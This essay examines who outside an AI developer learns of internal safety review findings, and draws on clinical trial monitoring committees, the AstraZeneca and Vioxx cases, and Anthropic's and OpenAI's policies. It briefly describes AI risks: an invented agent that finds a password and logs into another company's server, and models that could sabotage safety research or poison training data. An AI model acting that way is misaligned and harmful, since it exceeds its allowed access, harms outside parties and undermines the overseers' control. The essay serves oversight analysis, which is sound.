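# Who outside an AI developer learns what its internal safety reviews found

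## What are internal safety review findings, and who counts as an outside recipient?

An internal safety review is an AI developer's own assessment of the risks of a model or one of its uses, together with the recommendation or decision that follows. The most important reviews take place at frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their staff test whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, break into well-defended computer networks, speed up AI research, or work covertly against the people who run it. Managers then decide whether to keep training the model, use it inside the company, or release it.

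A finding is the conclusion that reviewers draw from test results. For example, "the model solved 11 of 40 break-in exercises" is a result, while "we cannot rule out that this model could attack a bank without human help" is a finding. Drawing that conclusion takes judgment, and the people who do it work for the company whose product a bad finding would delay, so it matters who else learns of the finding. Many clinical trials have a data monitoring committee for a similar purpose. Its members are independent experts who review the results as they accumulate and advise the trial's sponsor.

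Most of what the public knows about these reviews comes from safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses severe risks and what it does about them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar. A system card describes the tests and safeguards for a particular model, and the developer publishes it with that model.

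### One finding, from test to incident

The following case is invented. A developer has a new model a few weeks from the end of training. A test team gives it 40 exercises in simulated company networks, each with a hidden file to steal. The previous model stole 2 of the files. The new one steals 11, and in three of those runs it uses a software flaw that nobody on the team knew about. The developer now has raw data: scores, transcripts of everything the model did, and the test settings, such as the number of attempts and the time allowed. An outsider with all of this could redo the analysis and might reach a different conclusion, but the same material could also be of some help to someone trying to break into a real network.

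Six specialists then write an assessment. They conclude that they cannot rule out that the model could break into a well-defended network with no human guidance, and they give twenty pages of reasons. Nobody was guarding the simulated networks, which probably raised the model's score of 11 out of 40, but the team allowed only two hours per exercise, which probably lowered it. One specialist dissents because she thinks the time limit hid most of the model's ability. She wants the report to state outright that the model has crossed the company's danger threshold.

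A review group reads the assessment and recommends that staff use the model only on machines with no internet connection until better tests are ready. The executive in charge accepts this but lets one research team keep its internet access, under automated monitoring, because its work would otherwise stop for a month. Six weeks later, the team leaves an agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own using software tools) running overnight. The agent finds a password in an old file and logs in to another company's server.

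An outsider's understanding of that incident would depend on which pieces they had received. Someone who had only the conclusion would know that the developer was worried, but could not judge whether its precautions fitted the worry. If they also had the reasons, they could have asked about the two-hour limit. They would notice the exception for the research team only by comparing the recommendation with the decision, since each looks sensible alone. Someone who received only an incident report would learn about a password and a server, and might think the incident was an unforeseeable accident. Although the dissent would fit in a paragraph and is the easiest piece to share, it is also the most likely to be lost, because at each step someone condenses the previous document.

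A real case from August 2026 is partly similar. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI evaluated an unreleased model, Astra, and concluded that it could not rule out the "critical" level of cyber capability under its safety framework. OpenAI called this conclusion preliminary. It paused activities involving Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to evaluate the model's cyber capabilities before deployment. The public learned the conclusion and the precautions before release, which is earlier than is usual in the field. As Help Net Security reported it, the announcement did not include the scores or any account of disagreement among the reviewers.

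### Who reviews and who decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the usual arrangement fairly completely, though OpenAI was rewriting the document in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Test results go into a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders from different departments, reads it and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper tests. If the model has crossed one, a Safeguards Report describes the protections and the remaining risk, and the group recommends for or against deployment. The chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision. Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". When the group must give a single answer, the chair gives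 it. OpenAI commits to documenting the group's decision and reasoning, but the framework has no provision for a minority opinion.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out a similar procedure. In-house specialists draft the risk assessment, and colleagues look for its weak points. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will do.

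Executives decide whether to accept the risk that remains after testers have established, within limits, what a model can do. They have to weigh that risk against the benefits of going ahead and find the staff and money for safeguards, and boards ordinarily delegate such decisions to the people who run the company. The frameworks also began as company policies (Anthropic still calls its own voluntary), and the United States has no licensing authority for AI models that would have to approve the executives' decision. This arrangement is normal for a business, but its weakness is that the person who weighs the finding also answers for revenue and launch dates.

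### Findings that arise before any release

The invented incident happened during internal use, meaning a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before any public release. Researchers define internal deployment differently. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) restricts the term to systems available only to the organisation that develops them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) includes models that perform "privileged tasks" such as AI research, generating training data or evaluating other models, even when customers can use them too. The wider definition seems better for judging safety reviews, because a model that writes a company's training code can do much the same damage whether or not the public also has access to it.

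A model doing AI research could cause considerable damage. Charnock and colleagues point out that if it had aims its developers did not intend, or if an attacker had compromised it, it could manipulate safety research, insert vulnerabilities into code, or poison its successors' training data. To judge how likely this is, an outsider would want information that customers don't see. Their suggestions include how long models run without a human steering them and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

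Yet developers can use a model internally without publishing any document about it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that developers must disclose very little about internal development and use, and that most obligations begin when they release a system externally. A release also alerts governments and the public that a new model exists, which internal use does not. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, commits it to publishing details of its assessments "when a model launches". A developer needs no system card while only its staff use a model, even if they do so for months or the model never launches.

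There are exceptions. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic disclosed benchmark results and a marked jump in cyber capability for its Mythos model before release. That disclosure was voluntary. California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the summaries are confidential. In 2025, Stix and colleagues proposed that developers write system cards before internal use begins and share them with cleared staff and selected government agencies. They quoted a statement in the International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts, that "very little is publicly known about internal deployments". Outsiders know somewhat more now. In 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment.

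Meanwhile, safety reviews have moved earlier in a model's development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so some may never reach it. In a September 2026 post, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI went further and argued for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward for successful behaviour). If developers follow that advice, a growing share of findings will concern models the public has never heard of.

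### Recipients, by distance from management

An outside recipient is a person or body that learns a finding and does not belong to the management that made the decision. The nearest is the company's board, which is outside management but inside the company. Its directors can overrule or dismiss the chief executive, but they owe their duties to the company, often include the chief executive, and rely heavily on management for information. OpenAI, for example, describes its board's Safety and Security Committee as independent, and company leadership briefs it on the safety evaluations for major releases.

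A trust with power over the board, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, is one step further outside the company. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, but they elect part of its board. They also receive its Risk Reports, which are periodic accounts of the risks of Anthropic's models and its reasons for going ahead.

Developers also hire or invite private evaluators from other organisations. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the evaluation, they may get access to saved versions of models from partway through training, source code, training data, monitoring systems, and discussions with the engineers responsible. Most of this is evidence for the evaluators' own findings, and they may never learn what the company's review concluded.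 Their freedom to publish depends on the contract. Apollo's terms, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, allow OpenAI to request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

Government testing institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, answer to the state but usually test by agreement with the developer. Anthropic and OpenAI gave both institutes non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests. The institutes found ways around the classifiers, and Charnock and colleagues write that the companies used these findings to strengthen their safeguards. Regulators are more independent of the developer because they have a legal right to certain information. The main examples are the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services and the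 European Union's AI Office.

The last group is the public, which includes journalists, customers, rival developers and anyone who wants to misuse the model. That range of readers is the main argument for giving the public the least detailed version. Charnock and colleagues recommend publishing a high-level report and giving the sensitive details confidentially to evaluators and regulators.

Employees outside the review are hard to place in this order. At OpenAI, they may request a summary of the test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with limits on highly sensitive information, so some of them know more than any regulator. But they work under the managers who made the decision and have no official power to act on what they know.

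A recipient's distance from the developer is a separate matter from its power or knowledge. OpenAI's board can reverse a decision by the chief executive, while an invited evaluator can only report, even though the evaluator may well have seen more of the raw evidence than any director.

### Five questions about a channel

A channel is a defined route by which findings reach an outside recipient, with a set trigger, content and time limit. A chief executive who mentions a worrying result to a minister over dinner has informed an outsider but has not used a channel, because nothing obliges the executive to do it again. Five questions are enough to describe any channel and compare it with others.

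1. What triggers it? The trigger may be a release, a date in the calendar, an incident, or a change in the model or its use. Charnock and colleagues set out the trade-off. A fixed schedule is easier to enforce and verify; reports on significant changes are more informative, but rely on developers to notice and declare the change. They propose a combination, with a report at every significant change or every 90 days, whichever is sooner.
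2. What does it carry: raw data, the conclusion, the reasons, the dissent, or some selection from these?
3. Does it come before or after the decision? Advice is possible only before.
4. What may the recipient do? Possible powers run from asking questions, through publishing an opinion, to imposing a fine or stopping a release.
5. Who else may see it? A confidential report can be franker, but nobody outside the room can check it or use it.

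The questions can be tested on the system card, the most familiar channel. At OpenAI, a major deployment triggers publication. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the published information covers the scope of testing, the capability evaluations, the reasoning behind the deployment decision and any other decisive context, though the company may redact or summarise it to protect intellectual property or safety. The information is published after the deployment decision. Anyone can read it, criticise it and switch to another company. In the invented case, such a card would have appeared only at launch, after the agent had logged in to the other company's server.

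Readers of a system card also have to take much of it on trust. Charnock and colleagues concede that the same is true of the reports they propose on internal use. Without access to the models and the systems around them, outsiders can hardly confirm more than the developer chooses to disclose, and a developer could understate the risk. They still think the incentive to mislead is weak, because regulators can hold the written record against developers if their claims later prove false. That is plausible, but it works only if somebody outside the company eventually learns enough to contradict the record.

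## How do a clinical trial's monitoring findings reach regulators and ethics boards?

In a clinical trial, the data monitoring committee normally reports only to the sponsor. The sponsor passes on what it must, and sometimes more, to the regulator and to the investigators, who are the doctors running the trial at each site. The investigators inform their ethics boards. Regulators and ethics boards therefore tend to learn of a worrying finding through the sponsor, which has the most to lose from it.

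The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has published two documents on how data monitoring committees should work. *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) is final. *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) is meant to replace it, but in July 2026 FDA still listed it as a draft that was not in effect. Both are advice, and a sponsor may do things differently if it satisfies the regulations. Both also cite those binding regulations constantly, so it takes some care to tell what FDA requires from what it recommends.

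FDA requires a data monitoring committee only for emergency research conducted without the usual informed consent. It strongly recommends one for trials in which participants risk death or serious illness, and government funders such as the National Institutes of Health (NIH) have required them in some of their own trials. The idea goes back to 1967, when outside advisers to NIH argued that people closely involved in a trial may not be able to judge its early results objectively.

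A trial's data monitoring committee is only partly independent of the sponsor, which generally picks the members, defines their task and pays them. FDA acknowledges that committees are "rarely, if ever, entirely independent". To limit other ties, it says members should have no other ongoing financial relationship with the sponsor and should not be investigators in the trial. Before any analysis, a written charter should set out who will see which data. FDA may ask to see that charter before the trial begins.

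### Open and closed reports

FDA illustrates the committee's work with a trial of a new diabetes drug. People with diabetes already have more heart attacks than other people, so only a comparison between the groups can show whether the drug is to blame. Suppose that 3,000 patients take the drug, 3,000 take a placebo, and after a year 44 of them have had heart attacks (these numbers are invented). The committee receives a report in two parts. The open part gives the total number of heart attacks, the number of patients who have joined or dropped out, and how promptly the hospitals send in their data. The closed part shows that 30 of the patients who had heart attacks were on the drug and 14 were on the placebo.

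The meeting also has two parts. Sponsor staff, investigators and FDA officials may attend the open session, where they can warn the committee about problems such as unreliable records at one hospital. Only the members and the statistician who prepared the comparison attend the closed session. FDA prefers a statistician from outside the sponsor, but a company may use its own employee if it can credibly keep the results from everyone else at the company. Printed reports often label the groups A and B in case a copy is lost. FDA advises giving members the key, because they cannot weigh harm against benefit without knowing which group took the drug.

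The minutes of the closed session normally stay within the committee until the trial ends. FDA may then request them, along with the data behind each interim analysis. A committee that ignored a split of 30 to 14 would leave a record of having done so, but the regulator would usually read it only after the patients had finished taking the drug. (Sponsors' duties to publish results, which many have met late or not at all, are a separate matter.)

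### Why the comparison stays confidential

Confidentiality protects a trial from people who would act on its early results. FDA worries that even a facial expression could reveal them. A doctor who hears that the drug group is doing badly may enrol different patients or watch the current ones differently. A sponsor who knows the interim results can no longer change the trial without raising suspicion of bias. For example, another company's results might make it sensible to count strokes instead of heart attacks as the main outcome. If the sponsor has already seen the stroke data from its own trial, it cannot show that the data did not influence the switch, and no statistician can measure or remove the bias.

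Early results are also often wrong. If a drug does nothing and analysts test it once at the usual 5% level, they have a 5% chance of finding an effect that isn't there. If they test five times at even intervals as the data accumulate, the chance rises to about 14%. Trial designers therefore set stricter thresholds in advance for early tests.

Side effects add to the problem because a committee compares so many of them. With 44 heart attacks in two equal groups, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 30 to 14 in roughly one of every 40 trials. But the same committee may have compared the groups on sixty other conditions, and one or two of those comparisons would probably look just as bad by chance. FDA still usually considers it right to stop a trial on weaker evidence of harm than of benefit.

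An exception is when doctors expect severe toxicity, in which case the sponsor may need to follow the comparison between treatment groups as it develops. Sponsors also sometimes want an early look at the results to plan a factory or the next trial. FDA discourages this, but suggests that a sponsor with a compelling need send the committee written yes-or-no questions. Only staff who need the answer should get it, and they should then stay out of managing the trial.

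Trials keep findings confidential mainly because even a trustworthy recipient can do damage by knowing too much. That reason applies only weakly to AI developers. Showing a regulator a finished model's score on a set of break-in exercises does not change the score, although publishing the exercises could spoil them for later models. Developers' worries about trade secrets and misuse are mostly reasons to choose recipients carefully.

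### The recommendation and the sponsor's decision

Most reviews end with advice to continue the trial, and the committee's report to the sponsor may then be a single sentence saying so. Otherwise the committee can recommend stopping the trial, pausing enrolment, or making a change, such as lowering the dose or warning participants. In the diabetes trial, if most of the 30 patients had a history of heart attack, the committee might suggest excluding people with that history from now on.

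FDA wants the committee to explain a recommended change clearly while giving the sponsor only the minimum data needed to decide. These aims conflict, because a sponsor advised to exclude heart patients will guess what the committee has seen, however carefully the members word their letter. Neither version of FDA's advice describes how to report a dissent. The 2006 version recommends a chair who can move members towards consensus, so a sponsor could receive advice that appears unanimous without knowing that members disagreed.

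The sponsor then decides what to do. FDA describes the committee as advisory in almost all cases and says that FDA itself will rarely tell a sponsor what to do. But it strongly recommends that sponsors talk to FDA before ending any trial designed to investigate a possible safety problem.

### What the regulator must hear, and when

The main duty comes from a federal regulation, 21 CFR 312.32, which requires a sponsor to tell FDA and all participating investigators about any serious and unexpected suspected adverse reaction within 15 calendar days. A reaction is serious if it results in an outcome such as death, hospitalisation or lasting disability, unexpected if the existing information about the drug does not list it, and suspected if there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it. If the reaction is fatal or life-threatening, the sponsor must notify FDA within 7 calendar days.

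The 7-day deadline runs from when the sponsor first receives the information. The 15-day deadline runs from when the sponsor determines that the information qualifies for reporting, which leaves it some room to deliberate. A single case of an unusual liver injury can qualify, but heart attacks in people with diabetes qualify only if an analysis comparing the trial's groups indicates that they are more frequent on the drug. In a blinded trial, where patients, doctors and the sponsor do not know who is taking which treatment, the committee may be the only body that has seen such an analysis.

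The committee's advice has some legal force. If the committee recommends a change because of excess heart attacks, the sponsor must investigate whether it now has a finding to report. The sponsor still decides whether the drug may reasonably have caused the excess. If it concludes that the drug may have, it must send FDA the finding and the supporting information, which can include the committee's own report.

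A committee may also see an excess and recommend nothing. In the 2024 draft, FDA acknowledges that a committee's threshold for raising a concern may be higher than the threshold for reporting a possible serious risk to the regulator. This is reasonable, because if the diabetes drug also prevented a great deal of kidney failure, members could see the 30 heart attacks and still think the trial should continue. FDA would still want to hear about the heart attacks. The draft therefore describes a separate group that reviews unblinded safety data from all of a drug's trials, without seeing whether the drug works, and advises the sponsor on what to report. In some settings the monitoring committee could do both jobs.

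FDA also advises sponsors to pass on every safety recommendation, including those about harms too mild to trigger the rule. In *How to Run DMC?*, a commentary on a law firm's blog, Tobolowsky, Li and Clissold (2024) see a tension here between what the agency needs and what it wants. If a sponsor itself concludes that a drug poses an unreasonable and significant risk, it must stop the affected trials within five working days and notify FDA, the investigators and the ethics boards.

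European Union law has the same 7- and 15-day limits, but both run from when the sponsor becomes aware of the reaction. The reports go to a central database called EudraVigilance. Europe also relies on guidance for the committees. The European Medicines Agency's 2005 guideline and ICH E6(R3), the international standard for running trials, both give the committee an advisory role and leave decisions to the sponsor.

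### What ethics boards receive

Unlike the monitoring committee, an ethics board can stop a trial at the sites it oversees by suspending or withdrawing its approval. But the board generally sees only blinded data, so in the diabetes trial it might learn that there were 44 heart attacks but not how many occurred in each treatment group. A large trial may have dozens of ethics boards, each responsible for its own patients, but only one monitoring committee.

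Investigators must tell their ethics boards about unanticipated problems and changes to the trial. When the sponsor of a medical device trial learns of an unanticipated harmful effect, it must evaluate the effect and send the results directly to the boards within ten working days. The 2006 guidance says it may also be useful to tell boards when a monitoring committee has met, even if the committee found no problem.

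Under NIH's 1999 guidance, investigators in the multi-site trials it funds receive a short summary after each monitoring committee meeting and must forward it to their ethics boards. The summary confirms that the committee reviewed data from all sites on a given date, describes side effects for all treatment groups combined, and gives the committee's conclusion on whether the trial should change. NIH is now seeking public comment on an update to its wider monitoring policy, according to CITI Program's *Draft Update to Data and Safety Monitoring Policy*.

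These summaries contain little information, but an ethics board can learn from them that someone who can see the results for each treatment group has reviewed them recently. If the summaries stop arriving, the board has a reason to ask why.

| Step in a US drug trial | Required | Advised |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up a committee | Only for emergency research without the usual consent (some funders add their own rules) | When participants risk death or serious harm |
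| Committee to sponsor | No fixed form or deadline in FDA's rules | Written recommendation with reasons and the minimum data |
| Sponsor to FDA | Serious, unexpected suspected reactions within 15 days, or 7 if fatal or life-threatening | All safety recommendations, even about milder harms |
| Sponsor to investigators | The same reactions, within 15 days | Relevant parts of the committee's open report |
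| Investigator to ethics board | Unanticipated problems and changes to the trial; committee summaries in NIH-funded multi-site trials | Notice that the committee has met |

### A committee that went past the company: AstraZeneca, March 2021

FDA can ask a sponsor to arrange contact with the trial's data monitoring committee. Its 2006 guidance limited such requests to rare cases and urgent concerns, and Tobolowsky and colleagues point out that the 2024 draft drops those limits. But neither document includes a procedure for the committee to contact FDA directly if the sponsor ignores its advice or misdescribes the results.

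In AstraZeneca's American trial of its covid-19 vaccine, by contrast, the monitoring committee could write to the US government as well as to the company. The government helped pay for the trial, and the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, part of NIH, had set up the committee, which also monitored other federally supported vaccine trials.

On 22 March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that the vaccine was 79% effective against symptomatic covid-19 and 100% effective against severe disease and hospitalisation. The trial had 32,449 participants, two on the vaccine for every one on placebo. AstraZeneca calculated the 79% figure from 141 cases, using data up to 17 February, more than a month before the announcement. In the same press release the company reported that the committee had found no safety concerns.

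The committee had seen later data, and that night it wrote to AstraZeneca and federal officials. According to the *Washington Post*'s account of the letter, members had seen efficacy figures between 69% and 74% and had already urged the company to include the newer data. They accused the company of choosing the most favourable data over the most recent and complete. Shortly after midnight, the institute said in a public statement that the committee was concerned about possibly outdated information, and urged the company to release accurate, current figures as quickly as possible.

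AstraZeneca answered that it had used an interim analysis planned in advance and that the newer data looked consistent with it. On 25 March it published a fuller result of 76% efficacy, based on 190 cases (95% confidence interval 68% to 82%), with another 14 possible cases still under review. When the trial appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in September, the figure was 74%, based on 203 cases.

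Some scientists thought that the public rebuke hurt confidence in the vaccine more than the original announcement did. They had a point, since the correction was only three percentage points, well within the statistical uncertainty. But the newer data pointed to lower efficacy, which makes the committee's reaction easier to understand. A rough calculation from the two announcements suggests that the 49 added cases alone would give an efficacy somewhere in the 60s. That is too few cases to settle the matter, but a company that knew of them and published 79% was giving a rosier picture than it had to.

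The case also depended on unusual circumstances. The company had already published a comparison between the groups, so the usual reason for silence was much weaker, and the committee could check a public claim against data it held. The committee also had a government funder willing to go public within hours. If it had been in contact only with the company, it could have repeated its advice but would have had no established way to reach anyone else.

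### A signal that stayed inside: VIGOR, 1999–2000

The committee for Merck's VIGOR trial saw something much more serious. The trial compared rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx, with an older drug, naproxen, in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Merck hoped to show that rofecoxib caused fewer stomach ulcers and bleeds. The FDA had approved rofecoxib in May 1999, so people outside the trial were already taking it.

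In November 1999 the trial's monitoring committee learned that 79 of about 4,000 patients on rofecoxib had developed serious heart problems or died, compared with 41 on naproxen. When the committee met again in December, the risk on rofecoxib was still about double that on naproxen, and it voted to continue the trial. It had some grounds for this, because the trial had no placebo group and the gap might have meant that naproxen protected the heart, which became Merck's explanation. But it asked Merck to write a plan for analysing the heart data before the trial ended. The November figures became public in 2006, when NPR reported on documents from lawsuits against Merck.

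Merck wrote the analysis plan for the rofecoxib trial, under which heart problems counted only if they were reported by 10 February 2000, about a month before the cut-off for stomach problems. Three more patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks after the earlier date. The article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that November left them out, so it reported 17 heart attacks on rofecoxib instead of 20, compared with 4 in the other group. The journal's editors publicly criticised the omission in 2005.

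Merck publicly announced preliminary results on 27 March 2000, more than four months after the committee first saw the heart data. It submitted the study to FDA in June, about seven months after the committee saw the data. FDA added the cardiovascular findings to the drug's label in April 2002.

The committee's choice of message probably mattered a good deal, because a request for an analysis plan, unlike a recommendation to change or stop the trial for safety, gave Merck little that it clearly had to report. The comparison of 79 with 41 stayed in the closed report. The rules were also vaguer then, since FDA added an explicit duty to report on comparisons between groups only in 2010. Krumholz and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* in 2007 that the committee's chair had disclosed family holdings of Merck shares worth about $70,000 and had accepted a consulting contract with the company shortly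 before the trial ended. This does not show that the vote was wrong or that the money influenced it, but FDA now advises sponsors to avoid such ties.

In September 2004, the committee monitoring a later, placebo-controlled trial of rofecoxib recommended stopping the trial because of heart attacks and strokes. Merck contacted the FDA on 27 September and withdrew the drug worldwide three days later.

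## What do Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust learn?

Anthropic tells its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust what a safety review concluded and why, what other employees thought was wrong with it, and what the executives decided to do. But it normally tells them after the executives have decided. In clinical trials, by contrast, the data monitoring committee gives its advice before the sponsor decides.

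### From the draft to the boardroom

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, sets the current procedure. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive comments from colleagues and, usually, trusted outsiders before deciding whether to approve a Risk Report. Once they have approved it, they must "promptly" send the board and the Trust the report, their decisions and the internal feedback.

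The internal feedback is probably the most useful part of what directors and trustees receive. In the invented case, a specialist thought that a two-hour limit had hidden most of a model's ability. If she repeated this in her comments on a draft Risk Report, directors and trustees should be able to read it, unless someone had condensed the comments first, which the policy does not forbid. The list of what executives must pass on does not include the outsiders' comments.

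Risk Reports come out every three to six months. They cover every model Anthropic has released, but they cover models used only internally if Anthropic has determined that those models could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, either by acting against their developers' intentions or by automating research. If Anthropic makes such a determination between reports, it must publish a separate analysis within 30 days. It must also publish one when it releases a significantly more capable model. The duty to send internal feedback to the board and the Trust applies to the Risk Reports but not to these separate analyses.

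For example, suppose that Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on 1 March, starts using a new model internally on 1 April, and determines the same day that the model poses significantly greater risks. It must publish an analysis by 1 May. In mid-May, an agent running on the model logs in to another company's server. The next Risk Report, with the colleagues' criticism attached, could arrive as late as 1 September. It would have to discuss whether the April decision still looked reasonable given what had happened since.

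The trustees might well hear about the model sooner, because Anthropic promises to brief them "regularly" on training, capability tests, safeguards and risk analyses. But it doesn't say how often, and the people giving the briefings work for the executives who made the decision.

### When the case for going ahead rests on rivals

The board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report themselves when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. Marginal risk is what a model adds to the risk that other developers' models already pose. Suppose specialists put the chance of a serious AI-assisted attack in the coming year at 5% if Anthropic releases a model, and at 4.8% if it doesn't, because two rivals already sell something similar (again, the numbers are invented). An executive who looks at the 5% might hold the model back, but would probably release it if they looked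 at the difference of 0.2 percentage points instead. The executives at both rivals could reason the same way.

This argument was behind Anthropic's rewrite of its whole policy in February 2026. The company had previously promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In the July version, Anthropic wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. The argument may be correct, but it is very convenient for a company that wants to release a model, so there is good reason to make somebody else approve it.

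The exception will probably apply to only some Risk Reports, because the policy has two thresholds. If it applied to all of them, there would be two to four approvals a year. When Anthropic determines that the industry is imposing high risk and justifies going ahead "partly" by marginal risk, the report must also compare Anthropic with its competitors, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public. The board and the Trust vote only if marginal risk plays a "major role", so a report could include a long comparison with competitors without needing approval from anyone outside management.

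The policy does not define "major", and it leaves judgment calls about how to interpret and apply the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer is therefore the person who first judges whether a vote is needed, and is also one of the two people whose decision would be voted on.

The executives also choose which argument to make. They need no approval if they conclude that the risk is low because the safeguards work, but they do if they conclude that it is high and would be nearly as high without Anthropic. This gives them some reason to prefer the first conclusion. Anthropic has tried to limit this incentive by promising to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if Anthropic's own contribution is small. Directors and trustees will also see the report either way and can judge which argument it relies on, but the policy has no procedure for them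 to require a vote that the executives think unnecessary.

Timing is another problem. The board and the Trust approve the Risk Report, which covers models already on the market when Anthropic writes it. As the policy is worded, Anthropic could release a model in April because rivals had similar ones, publish the separate analysis, and ask for approval of the full report in September. Making the release wait for approval would better fit the purpose of the exception, but the policy doesn't clearly require this.

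Anthropic may start to cite its rivals more often when justifying risky models. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share prospectus, thezvi reads the core business plan as using AI to improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. He also concludes that Anthropic will not slow down frontier development on its own. A company that holds both views will find it hard to justify a risky model without mentioning the competition.

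### The Trust's powers since April 2026

Version 3.2 of the policy took effect on 29 April. According to Anthropic's change log (2026), it authorised the Trust to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers, and it formally required regular briefings.

The first of these is probably the most important. Anthropic commits to carrying out an external review of all or part of a report if the Trust asks for one, and the executives have no stated right to refuse. The trustees cannot rerun the tests themselves, and a well-written report can persuade a reader who doesn't know how such tests go wrong. A reviewer with the right experience might notice the two-hour limit. The reviewer sees the full text except where the law or Anthropic's legal rights require redactions.

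The power to approve reviewers stops the executives from choosing a friendly one on their own. Anthropic still proposes the names and must also consult the board. Its policy excludes organisations and people with a financial interest in the company, and people with family or romantic ties to anyone who works there.

The trustees may first read a report without the external reviewer's comments. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, then asks for comments within 30 days. The company says it would like the external review to be finished before the board and the Trust look at the report, and may require this later.

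*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes another right to information that the trustees had under the original design. The company's certificate of incorporation entitled them to advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the business or its organisation. Unlike a Risk Report, this notice comes before the event. But it covers board actions, and under the scaling policy two executives usually decide whether to release a model.

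### Alleged breaches, and the employees who see the full report

The board has a separate channel for complaints that Anthropic has broken its own policy. Employees can complain anonymously or under their names, and can choose between at least two recipients, one of whom is an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic must investigate the complaints and then update the board on all of them every quarter, including those it could not substantiate. If it substantiates one that involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly and may also tell the public. In March 2026, Anthropic published an update to the reporting rules that added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

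The fixed interval makes this channel more dependable than the Trust's briefings. It also includes unsubstantiated complaints, so directors can see patterns that the investigators missed or dismissed. But it covers only breaches, so if specialists follow every rule and conclude that a model is extremely dangerous, there is nothing to report through it.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had finished one set of tests three days late, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The second failing could be serious, because a test without those techniques can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic judged that all of the breaches posed minimal risk.

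If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one board member must receive it. The policy does not require that member to be from outside management, and both the chief executive and the president sit on the board.

Many employees can check the same Risk Report that the board receives. Under the July 2026 version, Anthropic shares the final, unredacted report with at least 200 employees, and a minimally redacted one with all staff who have regular clearance. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to thezvi, so 200 is roughly 4%. Employees with the unredacted report can compare it with the public one and complain if the redactions hide something important. They can also notice if the report omits a problem they know about from their own work, which a director would struggle to do.

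| Information or decision under version 3.4 | Board | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Report, executives' decisions and internal feedback | Receives them after the executives approve the report | The same |
| Risk Report in which marginal risk plays a major role | Must approve | Must approve |
| Briefings on training, tests and safeguards | Not mentioned | "Regularly" |
| Complaints about breaches of the policy | Every quarter, or promptly if serious | Not named as a recipient |
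| External review on request | Not mentioned | May request |
| Choice of external reviewers | Anthropic consults it | Must approve |
| Changes to the policy | Must approve | Anthropic consults it |

The last row affects all the others because the Trust has these rights under a policy that Anthropic describes as voluntary, and the board would only have to consult the Trust before removing those rights. The trustees' main protection is their power to choose the directors.

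### Seats and votes after the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the offering raised a record $81.3 billion. The prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), sets out who controls the company.

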